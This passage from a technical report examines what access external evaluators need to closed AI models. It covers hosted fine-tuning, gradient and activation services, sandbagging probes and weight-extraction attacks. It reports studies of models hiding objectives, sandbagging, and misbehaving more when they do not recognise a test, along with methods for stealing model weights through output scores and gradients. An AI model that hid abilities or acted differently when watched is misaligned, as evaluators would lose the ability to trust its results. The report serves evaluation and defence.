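3. The institute's computer calculates the loss and how much it would change with each of those four numbers. The results are +0.25 for A, −0.50 for B, +0.15 for C and +0.10 for D.
4. It sends these results back.
5. The server runs the model again and uses them to compute the gradient for the weights.

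The method relies on the chain rule from calculus. If ℓᵢ is the log-probability of letter i, then

∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂ℓᵢ) × (∂ℓᵢ/∂θ)

The institute calculates the first factor without needing the weights, and the server calculates the second without needing the loss function. The result is exact, but the extra run of the model increases computation by half and can triple the waiting time.

This design weakens one reason for treating custom losses as unusually sensitive, as Charnock and colleagues do by reserving them for AL3, their most permissive level. The user sees only the log-probabilities of tokens they chose, and AL2 already includes output probabilities. A developer that offers AL2 could therefore add custom losses of this type while revealing little more about the model's internals.

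Tinker's custom losses can depend only on log-probabilities, so an evaluator who wanted to train against a pattern in the model's activations would need a different service. Bucknall and Trager also count freezing parts of a model during training as a form of custom-loss access, which would need a separate setting.

Two other hosting companies have adopted similar interfaces. Fireworks AI uses Tinker's software to run custom losses through the same exchange of log-probabilities and gradients, and Baseten offers calls with the same names as Tinker's. An evaluator could probably write and debug its training program on an open-weight model, then reuse most of it if a closed developer supported the same calls.

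### Low-rank adaptation

Hosts often leave the model's original weights alone and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. For each matrix W that it adapts, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

Full fine-tuning could change all 67.1 million weights in a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. A rank-16 adapter for the same matrix has a B of 8,192 by 16 and an A of 16 by 8,192, so it trains 262,144 weights, or 0.39% as many. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Documentation*, from late 2025, gives a default rank of 32, which would mean 0.78% for this matrix, and a maximum of 128, which would mean 3.1%.

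Adapters suit hosted training because the developer can keep one copy of the model and attach a different adapter for each user. Adapter files are small, and removing the adapter restores the original model.

Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters match full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning and for supervised training on small datasets, but do significantly worse on large datasets, such as those with billions of tokens. As a very rough rule, the company recommends at least as many adapter weights as there are tokens in the training answers. If each of the institute's 300 answers is 200 tokens long, they total 60,000 tokens, and a rank-16 adapter on a single large matrix would be big enough.

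The rule gives a different result for someone who trains a model on a billion tokens of virology papers. A rank-32 adapter covering 500 matrices of this size would have about 262 million weights, roughly a quarter of the number of tokens. If training the adapter didn't make the model more dangerous, full fine-tuning still might. So an evaluator with adapter access can test for knowledge that a little training brings out, but can't rule out that a well-funded group with the full weights might add more.

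Thinking Machines Lab sells only adapter training, so it has a commercial interest in these findings, although it acknowledges the weakness on large datasets. *Tinker*, its 2026 overview of the service, still claims equal performance only for "many important use cases", especially reinforcement learning. The lab's comparison also concerns how well models learn ordinary tasks, and an ability that a model is deliberately hiding might respond differently to adapter training.

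Poor settings can also make an adapter look worse than it is. LoRA needs a much higher learning rate (step size) than full fine-tuning, often by a factor of 20 to 100. The company's calculator gives a factor of 32 for a small Llama model and 128 for a 70-billion-parameter one. People who reuse the rate from full fine-tuning often conclude that LoRA works badly, and an evaluator who did so could conclude that a dangerous model was safe.

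### Commercial services in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting training jobs on 7 May 2026 from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it extended this restriction to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027, but they can keep using their trained models until OpenAI retires the underlying versions.

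The models available for fine-tuning are also old. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only three versions of GPT-4.1 for supervised training, all from April 2025. Reinforcement fine-tuning worked only with o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026. In December, an institute that had never used the platform couldn't train these models, let alone GPT-6 Astra.

The closure also weakens the AI Evaluator Forum's recommendation that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model whenever its users can. If OpenAI offers fine-tuning to no customers, it can follow the recommendation without offering it to any evaluator. From 6 January 2027, customers will no longer be able to start jobs on the platform to train away a model's safeguards. But the closure won't help anyone find out whether a model is hiding an ability, or what a thief could do with stolen weights.

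Microsoft has sold fine-tuning of OpenAI models through its own cloud. Its current platform, Foundry, uses low-rank training and separates permission to train a model from permission to deploy it. A developer could adapt that separation for evaluators. For example, it could let the institute start training jobs but require approval before anyone queries a model trained on hazardous biology.

A fine-tuning service does not necessarily cover closed models. In March 2026 Amazon added 12 models to its SageMaker fine-tuning service, with supervised, preference and reinforcement training (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). All 12 are open-weight, so an evaluator could train them elsewhere. For closed models, Amazon's Bedrock service has offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and Google's Vertex AI has offered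 supervised tuning of some Gemini models. It is unclear what either still offers in late 2026.

Thinking Machines Lab opened Tinker to everyone in December 2025 and added Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters (Thinking Machines Lab, *Tinker*). So its low-level interface works on very large models and with ordinary customers. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the service as the same kind of training interface that leading laboratories use internally. If that is right, a closed developer wouldn't have to invent the training system, but would still have to make it safe for outsiders.

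Tinker briefly came close to offering hosted training on a closed model. According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), the company behind Tinker released Inkling 2 Small on 6 November 2026 and let developers train it through Tinker, a week before it planned to publish the weights. Because it already planned to publish them, the company had less to lose from a leak than a developer that means to keep its weights private.

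The same report describes a demonstration in which Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a much smaller model by itself. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its mistakes. The work took 4 hours 17 minutes, cost $426 and reduced the smaller model's prediction error by about 15%. This is the company's own example, and a frontier model would cost more to train, but an evaluator with little time could hand much of the routine work to an AI agent.

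### What the usual restrictions prevent

Companies design commercial fine-tuning for customers who want a useful and harmless product. An evaluator often wants to know how harmful the model can become, so restrictions that barely affect a customer can ruin an evaluation.

| Restriction | Example | What an evaluator can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Older or smaller models only | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini at OpenAI | Whether a new frontier model has the ability |
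| Screening of training data | OpenAI screens files for reinforcement fine-tuning | Anything about topics the screen blocks |
| Safety checks on the trained model | OpenAI blocks models that fail any of 13 categories | How harmful the model becomes after training |
| Hidden or fixed settings | OpenAI customers set a learning-rate multiplier | Whether training failed because of the model or the settings |
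| Limits on data or adapter size | OpenAI's cap of 50,000 examples for reinforcement fine-tuning; Tinker's maximum rank of 128 | What a larger training effort could achieve |
| Few saved checkpoints | OpenAI keeps the last three epochs of a supervised job | How quickly an ability appeared |

The size limits would hardly affect the institute, which has only 300 examples. The hidden settings are a bigger problem. OpenAI lets a customer double or halve the learning rate, but the customer doesn't know the base rate. If the model's score stays at 30% after fine-tuning, the institute can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the learning rate was too low. A clear account of the training method, which Bucknall and Trager request, would address this.

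The check on the finished model is the most damaging restriction. OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model for behaviour such as giving advice on illicit acts, and blocks it if too many replies fail. If the institute wants to show that fine-tuning on 100 examples can remove a model's refusals, the service is likely to block the model when the experiment succeeds. The institute would learn which categories failed, which is some evidence, but it couldn't measure what the model can now do.

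Developers have good reasons for these checks. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes how fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training even when the data contains nothing harmful. A host that sells fine-tuning to the public therefore needs to test the resulting model as well as screen the data. Microsoft did both for GPT-4o and GPT-4, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*.

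The checks can also change without notice. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that the same dataset and settings that had once produced an approved model now produced a rejected one. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem. Customers in another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, complained that the service had rejected harmless files as unsafe without explaining why. These customers may have misjudged their own data, but evaluators need a repeated experiment to be treated the same way each time.

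### Terms for customers and terms for evaluators

Access to fine-tuning depends on what customers pay and, sometimes, who they are. When OpenAI launched reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini, it limited access to verified organisations, while any paying customer could run supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 nano, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*. No developer has published similar terms for evaluators who want to train its newest closed model.

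An evaluator would need several exceptions to the customer terms. It would need access to the newest model before release, whereas customers usually get older ones. Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning, in which the developer's screen doesn't reject the evaluator's training data. The developer would also have to exempt the trained model from the safety block while preventing anyone else from using it. Granting these exemptions to the general public would be reckless, but a developer could grant them to a named institute for an agreed experiment.

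Evaluators need different data-sharing terms from commercial customers. OpenAI has offered customers a discount on using their fine-tuned models if they share their training data with the company. That may suit a business training a customer-service assistant, but an evaluation institute should refuse, to keep its questions out of the next model's training data.

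## Gradients, activations and probes computed on the developer's servers

The biology institute also wants to train a probe for sandbagging, which requires no change to the model. The developer's servers would run the model and could return its activations, a probe's scores, or one of three kinds of gradient.

### Three kinds of gradient

A model with a single layer is enough to show how the gradients differ. The layer multiplies two input numbers, x, by a grid of weights, W, to produce two activations, h:

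h = Wx, where x = (1, 2) and the rows of W are (0.6, −0.5) and (0.2, 0.4)

The first activation, −0.4, is the model's score for B, the right answer to the virus-culture question. The second, 1.0, is its score for everything else. Converting these scores to probabilities gives B about 0.2, as before, and the loss L is about 1.62.

| Gradient with respect to | Formula | Value in the example | Main use for an evaluator |
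|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | g = ∂L/∂h | (−0.8, 0.8) | Finding which internal parts of the model affect an answer |
| Inputs | ∂L/∂x = Wᵀg | (−0.32, 0.72) | Finding which words affect an answer; searching for harmful prompts |
| Weights | ∂L/∂W = g xᵀ | Rows (−0.8, −1.6) and (0.8, 1.6) | Fine-tuning |

A real language model first turns each word into a long list of numbers, and the input gradient applies to those numbers. Suppose the second input here represents the word "virus". Its gradient is positive, so increasing that input would raise the loss and push the model further from B. The institute might then reword the question to see whether the model is reacting to the topic. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also suggest using gradients to look for backdoors.

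Gradients for activations help to locate behaviour inside the model. In a technique called activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes. The institute could copy them from a run in which it told the model to fail into a normal run, one layer at a time, to find where the instruction takes effect. Each location needs its own run. Attribution patching is a cheaper version that estimates the effect of every copy from a single set of gradients:

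change in L ≈ g · (h′ − h)

where h′ is the activation from the other run. If h′ were (0, 1) in the example, the estimate would be −0.32, and the true change is −0.31. The approximation gets worse as the two activations move further apart, so researchers usually check the most promising locations with real patches.

Evaluators rarely need to see the weight gradient. It has one number for every weight, so at two bytes per number, a model with a trillion weights would produce about 2 terabytes at each training step. A fine-tuning server uses the gradient to update the model and then discards it. Input gradients are much smaller, but they are weighted sums of the rows of the weight matrix W, so a developer has to consider what many of them together would reveal about the weights.

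### How to train a probe

The institute needs to train its probe on questions that the model clearly can answer, such as 300 on ordinary school biology that the model normally gets right. It can't use the hazardous questions, because the model may already be holding back on them and the institute wouldn't know which answers to label as honest.

1. **Label the prompts.** The institute asks each question twice, once normally and once with an instruction to answer wrongly. It labels the normal answers 0 and the deliberate failures 1.
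2. **Record activations.** The server saves the activations at one chosen layer while the model writes each answer. In Llama 3.3 70B, that means 8,192 numbers per token. For longer answers, it can average them over the tokens.
3. **Fit the classifier.** Using 200 of the questions, and so 400 answers, the institute trains a logistic regression. This simple classifier gives each activation a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of deliberate failure.
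4. **Test it.** The institute scores the answers to the other 100 questions, which the probe has never seen.
5. **Set a threshold.** It uses 50 of those 100 questions to choose the score above which an answer counts as suspicious, then checks the error rates on the last 50.

In symbols, the probe's output and its training loss are

p = σ(w · h + b)

L = − Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

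where y is the label, and w and b are the numbers the probe learns. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with 8,193 adjustable numbers could fit 400 examples perfectly and still fail on new ones.

The usual measure in step 4 is AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen deliberate failure a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.0. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, but the probe's practical value does. If the institute sets the threshold so that the probe flags 2% of honest answers, it should expect about 4 false alarms among its 200 hazardous questions. If the probe flags 110, the institute has good reason to suspect sandbagging. A count of 3 is reassuring only if the probe can detect sandbagging that nobody asked for, since it may have learned to detect only the instruction to fail.

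The institute should also use only the training questions to choose which layer to probe. Otherwise it could try 80 layers, report the best result on the test questions and so overstate how well the probe works.

### Exporting activations or training inside the host

The developer could send the recorded activations to the institute, which would train the probe on its own computers. Or the institute could send its labels and training instructions to the developer's servers, which would train the probe and return only the scores.

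Exporting gives the institute more freedom to try several kinds of probe, look for mislabelled examples and check whether the server recorded the wrong tokens. If it exports one averaged reading per answer from one layer, its 600 answers would take up about 10 megabytes. But the files grow quickly when researchers keep several layers and every token. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, stored roughly 70 gigabytes for about 20,000 conversations with four models.

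Training the probe inside the host reduces the output to a few kilobytes and hides the number of activations per layer, a detail of the model's design. But the institute has to debug the probe without seeing its inputs, and the developer keeps a copy. The developer could later use that copy to train a model until the probe no longer detected the behaviour, without removing the behaviour itself. The institute would want an agreement that forbids this and requires the developer to delete the probe. Keeping the labels private would help little, because under either design the developer could see which prompts instruct the model to fail.

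As a compromise, a host could return compressed activations, which would let the institute try different probes with a small loss of accuracy. Goyal and colleagues compressed each activation list to 256 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. With activations from one hidden layer and 3,000 conversations, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.971 to 0.997 on the compressed numbers, depending on the model, compared with 0.994 to 1.000 on the full lists. Goyal and colleagues compressed the lists to keep their probes small and weren't trying to protect the weights, so their result doesn't establish how much secrecy the compression provides.

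Training inside the host, with a small sample of activations for the institute to inspect, seems better for a first service. The institute could use the sample to catch mistakes and would still get a score for every question.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Researchers already use such a service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), for openly published models. Northeastern University developed it with funding from the US National Science Foundation, and it runs on a computing cluster in Illinois. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the hosted models, and users can request others, including checkpoints. Access is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users need an American affiliation or collaborator. Anyone can run the software on their own machines.

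Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a system in which the researcher writes a short program using NNsight, an extension of PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. The program specifies which activations to read, what to calculate from them and which activations to change. NNsight converts the program into a graph of operations and sends the graph to the server as text. The server runs those operations between the model's own steps and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

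In one example, a program sets three activations in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 while the model processes the prompt "The truth is the". This makes the model continue with "lie" instead of "truth". The edit takes one line of code and affects only the researcher's own run. A program can't use a value from a late layer to edit an earlier layer in the same run, because the model computes the earlier layer first.

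NNsight also provides gradients and can run training loops. With it, the institute could write one program that runs the model, reads a layer, applies the probe and saves a single score. If the program also saved the activations, it would follow the export design. The same interface supports both designs, and the host would only have to decide which values a user may save.

Many users can share one loaded copy of a model because the server accepts a defined set of operations and keeps their edits separate. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, a system that Anthropic built for its own researchers. Garçon let researchers run any code on the server, so sharing was unsafe and each user needed a separate copy. With Garçon, a closed developer had given its staff remote access to model internals by 2021.

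Calculating on the server also saves time. Petals, another system for sharing large models, sends activations to the user's computer for editing and then back again. NDIF edits them and calculates the result on the server, which made it much faster than Petals when Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the two on activation patching.

### What a closed frontier model would require

NDIF doesn't host closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say it would be technically feasible for companies to adopt their approach, but a developer would need to make several changes.

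The developer would first need to stop users from reading the weights. NDIF advertises access to a model's parameters, which is harmless when anyone can download them. Removing the command that reads parameters directly wouldn't be enough, because users could still work out weights from activations. In the one-layer example, a user who set x to (1, 0) and read back h would get (0.6, 0.2), the first column of W. The developer would also have to restrict which edits and reads users can combine, or how much data they can retrieve.

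In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024), who helped to create NDIF, proposes contracts that forbid copying the weights, along with a cap on outgoing data. The cap would be low enough that stealing the weights would take all the service's users together months or years. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes, so copying it directly under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day would take about five and a half years. The institute's activations would use a hundredth of one day's allowance. A cap gives less protection against someone who wants only part of the model, or who can work out its properties from a few well-chosen results.

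NNsight users also download an outline of the model, without its weights, so that their programs can refer to specific layers. The developer of a closed model may regard this outline as a trade secret. The developer could instead let evaluators specify a layer by its relative position, such as 60% of the way through the model, which is how Goyal and colleagues chose their layers.

The developer would probably also need a separate installation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that the standard software for serving models quickly doesn't let users inspect or modify a model's internals. Keeping another copy of a frontier model loaded for evaluators would be expensive, although producing the probe data takes little compute. Goyal and colleagues used 2.4 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to record activations for their four models' main dataset.

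Bau also suggests neutral hosts, which would have no commercial reason to misuse an evaluator's data. Using one would ease the institute's worry about its questions, but the developer would have to give the host its weights. Few developers are likely to accept that for their newest model, so a restricted service on their own servers is more realistic.

### How much access an audit needs

An evaluator may ask for activations when asking the model more questions would work just as well. Goyal and colleagues tested this on three audit tasks by jointly varying access to the model's internals, the amount of data, and the size of the evaluator's probe, which they call compute. The probes were small neural networks.

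| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How large is the gap between two groups in what the model predicts on average? | Did the developer pass off the answer to another input as the answer to this one? | Was the model lying in this reply? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
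| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

On the fairness task, more internal access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the fairness gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which an evaluator can see without internal access.

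The results for manipulated answers were nearly the opposite. The simulated developer chose a substitute input that produced the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. A probe given only the prediction had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of its size or the amount of data. On average, access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, access to the last hidden layer by 0.06, and access to the first hidden layer by 0.05. Access to the middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

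On the lie task, nearly all the benefit of internal access came from one hidden layer close to the output. It raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. These are the averages for the four language models with the largest probe:

| Access | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

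More data can make up for much of the missing access, but on average not all of it. Probes trained on 3,000 conversations without access to a hidden layer did slightly worse on average than probes trained on 100 conversations with access to one. The results varied by model. For Mistral, the probe scored 0.88 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, and 0.85 with 100 conversations and one layer. For Gemma, both probes scored 0.93. For Qwen, the probe with more data scored only 0.88, while the one with a hidden layer scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 on average.

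Goyal and colleagues call resources "fungible" when an evaluator can trade one for another like this and get the same quality of audit. They conclude that rules should specify access, data and compute together for each kind of audit. An institute negotiating with a developer that won't release activations can ask for many more queries instead, and for some tasks that will be enough. More queries wouldn't have helped on the manipulation task, where the prediction alone gave no useful signal.

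The comparison may overstate the value of activations because the probe without them received the reply as a compressed count of its words, so it couldn't analyze an argument or check a fact as a person or another language model could. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might achieve more with the same resources.

Their most important result for the institute is that the probes were much worse at detecting new kinds of lies. All the probes were trained on conversations in which the model was instructed either to deceive or to be truthful. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on further lies of that type but only 0.67 on other types. More data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the instructed lies.

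One of the new types of deliberate failure closely resembles the institute's problem. A user announces a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question about dangerous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and the model picks a different letter from its normal answer. Full-access probes had an AUROC of 0.49 on Llama, 0.47 on Mistral and 0.74 on Qwen. On Llama and Mistral, word probabilities alone worked slightly better. An institute that trained its probe on instructed failures could get excellent test results and still miss failures the model wasn't instructed to produce. It should keep at least one different kind of deliberate failure out of the training data and report how the probe does on it.

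These results concern access to activations. Goyal and colleagues didn't vary fine-tuning, and they suggest extending the work to weights and training data later. Their rates of exchange don't include how many extra queries would make up for being unable to train a model.

### The hidden-objective auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this goal. Teams of human investigators who didn't know the goal then tried to discover it by examining the model's behaviour, internals and training data.

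Several teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues describe the result as a contrast in access, in which a team with the weights and training data succeeded and a team limited to an API did not. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data, which the API team lacked along with the weights.

The game therefore doesn't show how much internal access helped. The failed team had neither the weights nor the data, so the lack of either could explain its failure, as could differences in skill or luck. To separate these explanations, the organisers would have needed several teams with only the weights and several with only the data. The game also used only one model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with a game that had ten models but only one investigating team, which made it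 hard to judge each method separately.

Anthropic later recreated the model with the hidden objective using Llama 3.3 70B. Simple black-box methods failed to uncover the objective, but a recurring pattern in the activations, which researchers had linked to reinforcement learning, was a clue. This is better evidence that access to internals can help uncover a hidden objective, although the investigators already knew what they were looking for.

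AI agents allow fairer comparisons, because researchers can repeat the same investigation many times with and without a given tool. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* applies this approach to the original game, among other tests. Researchers could also use it to measure how much hosted gradients or fine-tuning would add, by giving those tools to only some of the agents.

### Apollo's case for internal access

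Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that evaluators need internal access because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A model that recognises a test could behave well to pass it, then act differently after release. Evaluators can sometimes see this recognition in the model's chain of thought, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

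Apollo's best evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI on o3. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from o3's reasoning, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model's belief that it was being tested seems to have affected its behaviour, and ordinary testing would have understated the rate of misbehaviour by nearly half.

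The evidence for unspoken test awareness comes from Anthropic. Its model Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, but probes found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with test awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

Apollo recommends that evaluators get access to at least raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also recommends that outsiders be able to suppress test awareness if the developer does so in its own evaluations. Apollo wants external evaluators to have the same access internal ones had, unless the developer can show that an alternative works equally well. It notes that the EU Code of Practice already lists activations and gradients as access that in-house evaluators may need. Apollo's business is testing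 models, so it would benefit from these changes, but its argument for equal access is sound, because an outsider checking a developer's results will probably need any tool the developer needed to trust them.

The best evidence against Apollo's position comes from *AuditBench* (2026), which compared 13 sets of tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. An AI agent used the tools to look for the behaviour. It succeeded most often with black-box tools in which a second model generated many varied prompts, and less often with tools for reading the models' internals. An evaluator with a limited budget might therefore find more problems by writing better prompts than by negotiating for access to activations.

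Apollo could reasonably reply that better prompts won't help if the model recognises all of them as tests. AuditBench mostly measures whether an investigator can find a behaviour that the right prompt would bring out. But this reply also creates a difficulty for the probes, because nobody has ground truth for what a model recognises without saying so. That makes the 6.5% figure hard to check. Goyal and colleagues also found that probes can fail badly outside the situations they were trained on.

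Apollo's case is therefore stronger for changing activations than for reading them. If suppressing test awareness makes a model misbehave more, evaluators can see the misbehaviour directly, whether or not they trust the probe. The calculation is simple. If v is a direction in the activations that represents test awareness, with length 1, the server replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h · v) v

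which removes that component and leaves the rest alone. The institute would run its 200 questions with and without the change. It would also need to repeat the test with several random directions, because disturbing a model's activations can alter its answers for reasons unrelated to awareness. The server would return only ordinary replies, so a developer could offer this test without releasing a single activation.

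## What returned results can reveal about the weights

On a hosted service the weights stay on the developer's servers, but every number the service returns depends on them:

r = f(θ, x)

The evaluator knows what they submitted and what result came back, so each result is an equation with the weights as unknowns. Developers object that someone who can choose the inputs freely and collect enough results might solve for some of the weights, or work out design details that competitors would like to know. Ordinary text replies reveal little of this information, because the server reduces its calculations to a few words. Word probabilities, activations and gradients reveal more of those calculations.

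### How output scores reveal a model's width

A model's width is the number of activations each layer passes on for every token, such as 8,192 in Llama 3.3 70B. Developers often keep it secret because it is a clue to the model's total size. In its last step, the model turns its final activations, g, into a score for every token it could write next:

z = Wg

A tiny model with two final activations, a and b, might give three possible next words the scores a + b, a − b and 2a. The third score then equals the sum of the other two for every prompt. An outsider who sees the scores for a few prompts can spot this pattern and conclude that all three scores are computed from only two numbers.

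A large model might have 8,192 final activations and 100,000 possible tokens. Once an outsider has slightly more than 8,192 full lists of token scores, each new list is a linear combination of earlier ones, and the point where this starts reveals the model's width, which is the number of final activations. The same lists also determine W, the last layer of weights, up to a change of coordinates that leaves every score the same.

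Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that this worked on commercial models. OpenAI and Google didn't provide full lists of scores, but they showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Together, these features let the researchers reconstruct the lists. They tried it on five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

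| Model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023 version) | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. To protect the weights, Carlini and colleagues didn't recover the last layer of the GPT-3.5 models, and they withheld those models' widths at OpenAI's request. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness and published an estimated width of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

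The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 65-billion-weight version of Llama, it has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, about 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from someone learning these weights, and no obvious way to reach the layers below, where the calculations are not simple linear combinations. In an accompanying blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they answered "Probably not" when asked if the attack could extend to a whole model.

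The researchers who developed the attack warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its service after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted requests that adjusted token scores and returned probabilities together, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never let users adjust token scores, so its models weren't vulnerable to it.

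A hosted training service could reopen this gap. Tinker's custom-loss exchange returns the log-probability of any token the user names, which would make the lists easier to collect than they were in 2023. But the biology institute needs scores only for the letters A to D. If the service always returns scores for just those four tokens, the lists can never contain more than four independent numbers, and this method can't find the width. The developer could therefore allow the institute's custom loss and still keep the width secret by fixing the four tokens in advance.

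### Why gradients reveal more than answers

Consider a model with three weights, (3, −2, 5), that multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. Each output is one number, so an outsider needs three outputs to work out the three weights. The gradient with respect to the inputs is (3, −2, 5), so a single gradient reveals all three weights.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) tested how far the advantage of gradients over ordinary answers extends to more complicated models. The work was motivated by companies that explain a model's decisions by showing which parts of an input mattered most, often using input gradients. For a simple image classifier with 784 weights, one gradient was enough to recover the weights, compared with 784 ordinary answers. The paper also proved that for a certain kind of two-layer network, gradients reduce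 the number of queries needed roughly in proportion to the number of input features.

For larger networks, they trained a copy to match the original's answers and gradients, then measured the copy's accuracy.

| Original model | With gradients | With answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 10 queries | 1,000 queries |
| Small network, photographs | 100 queries | 10,000 queries |
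| Two larger networks, photographs | About a tenth as many as with answers only | – |

The advantage shrank as the networks grew. A gradient from a deep model combines the effects of many layers, so nobody can get one layer's weights directly from it. A copy can also be accurate without having the same weights.

These results are a poor guide to how many gradients it would take to reconstruct part of a frontier model, which is vastly larger and has a different design. Carlini and colleagues list other reasons why earlier attacks of this kind don't work on commercial language models. Users can submit only whole tokens, but the attacks need finely adjusted numerical inputs, and the services return results with limited precision. A service that lets evaluators edit activations and read precise gradients would remove both obstacles, so the difficulty of attacking today's commercial services is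 weak evidence that such a service would be safe.

### Newer results

Most research since 2024 suggests that it is hard to learn much more about the weights from output scores alone. Many models rescale their final activations to a fixed length just before the last layer, which confines the scores to a high-dimensional ellipse. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, used this to recover the last layer more fully in a model with a million weights and a width of 64. The number of queries grows slightly faster than the cube of the width, and the computing time grows with the sixth power of the width. Going from a width of 64 to 8,192 would take over 2 million times as many queries and about 4 trillion times as much computing, making the method impractical for large models. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*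 (2026) points out that the computation required is high but still polynomial, so it doesn't give the kind of protection that good encryption does.

Outputs may contain no information about weights below the last layer. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy model in which 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one grid could change without affecting any output, because no available input made use of them, so no amount of querying could recover them. This may not hold for a service that lets users edit activations, because they could then feed inputs to the layer that no prompt would produce.

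Two papers from August 2026 study parts of a language model more directly. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* is about recovering the directions of hidden weights from second derivatives (how a gradient changes as the input changes). *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* is about recovering the weights of a single block separated from the rest of the model. Neither recovers a complete large language model. But an evaluator who could set the activations entering a block and read those leaving it would have something close to an isolated block. Developers should therefore be more careful about offering both operations together than about offering either alone.

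### Comparing the size of results

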